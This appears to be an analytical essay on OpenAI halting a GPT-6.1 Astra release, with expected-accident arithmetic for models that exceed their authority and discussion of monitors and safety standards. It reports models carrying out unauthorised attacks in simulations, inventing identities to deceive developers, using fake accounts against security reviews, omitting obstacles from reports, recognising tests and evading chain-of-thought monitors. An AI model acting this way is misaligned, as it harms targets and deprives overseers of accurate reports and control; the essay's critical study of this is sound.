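A capability threshold alone would not have stopped the release, since OpenAI had already sold a model at the Critical level. The model failed a standard of behaviour. A risk threshold would have required a further calculation. Suppose people give the model 100 million tasks a year, it exceeds its authority in one task in 10,000, and one in 100,000 of those cases does serious damage. The expected number of serious accidents is:

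100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.00001 = 0.1 a year

If the limit is one serious accident in 20 years, or 0.05 a year, the model fails. With a monitor that stops 90 per cent of the accidents, the figure drops to 0.01 and the model passes. Tests can give a rough idea of how often a model exceeds its authority, but it is much harder to learn how often this causes serious damage. If it does so one time in 1,000, the model causes ten accidents a year without the monitor and one a year with it. A model that misreports its work also makes the 90 per cent figure harder to trust. OpenAI was therefore sensible to act on the behaviour without waiting for a reliable estimate of the risk.

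In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for its decision but calls it "negligent and naive" to leave such choices to private firms. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's competitors might not show the same restraint. Jackson also doubts that the announcement was a publicity stunt, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

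OpenAI continued to sell GPT-6 Astra after Britain's AI Security Institute reported, on the day of the announcement, that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

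OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 while working on its faults. GPT-6.2 Astra, the November release, tends to leave obstacles out of its reports, which is uncomfortably close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It was OpenAI's first released model to reach the company's High level for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz thinks alignment scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

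OpenAI stopped a model that behaved worse than its predecessor and released one that behaved about as well. If its standard is roughly that a new model must behave no worse than the last, that standard doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose each new model exceeds its authority on the same share of tasks as the last, but people give it ten times as many tasks. There will be ten times as many unauthorised actions, and a more capable model can do more damage with each one.
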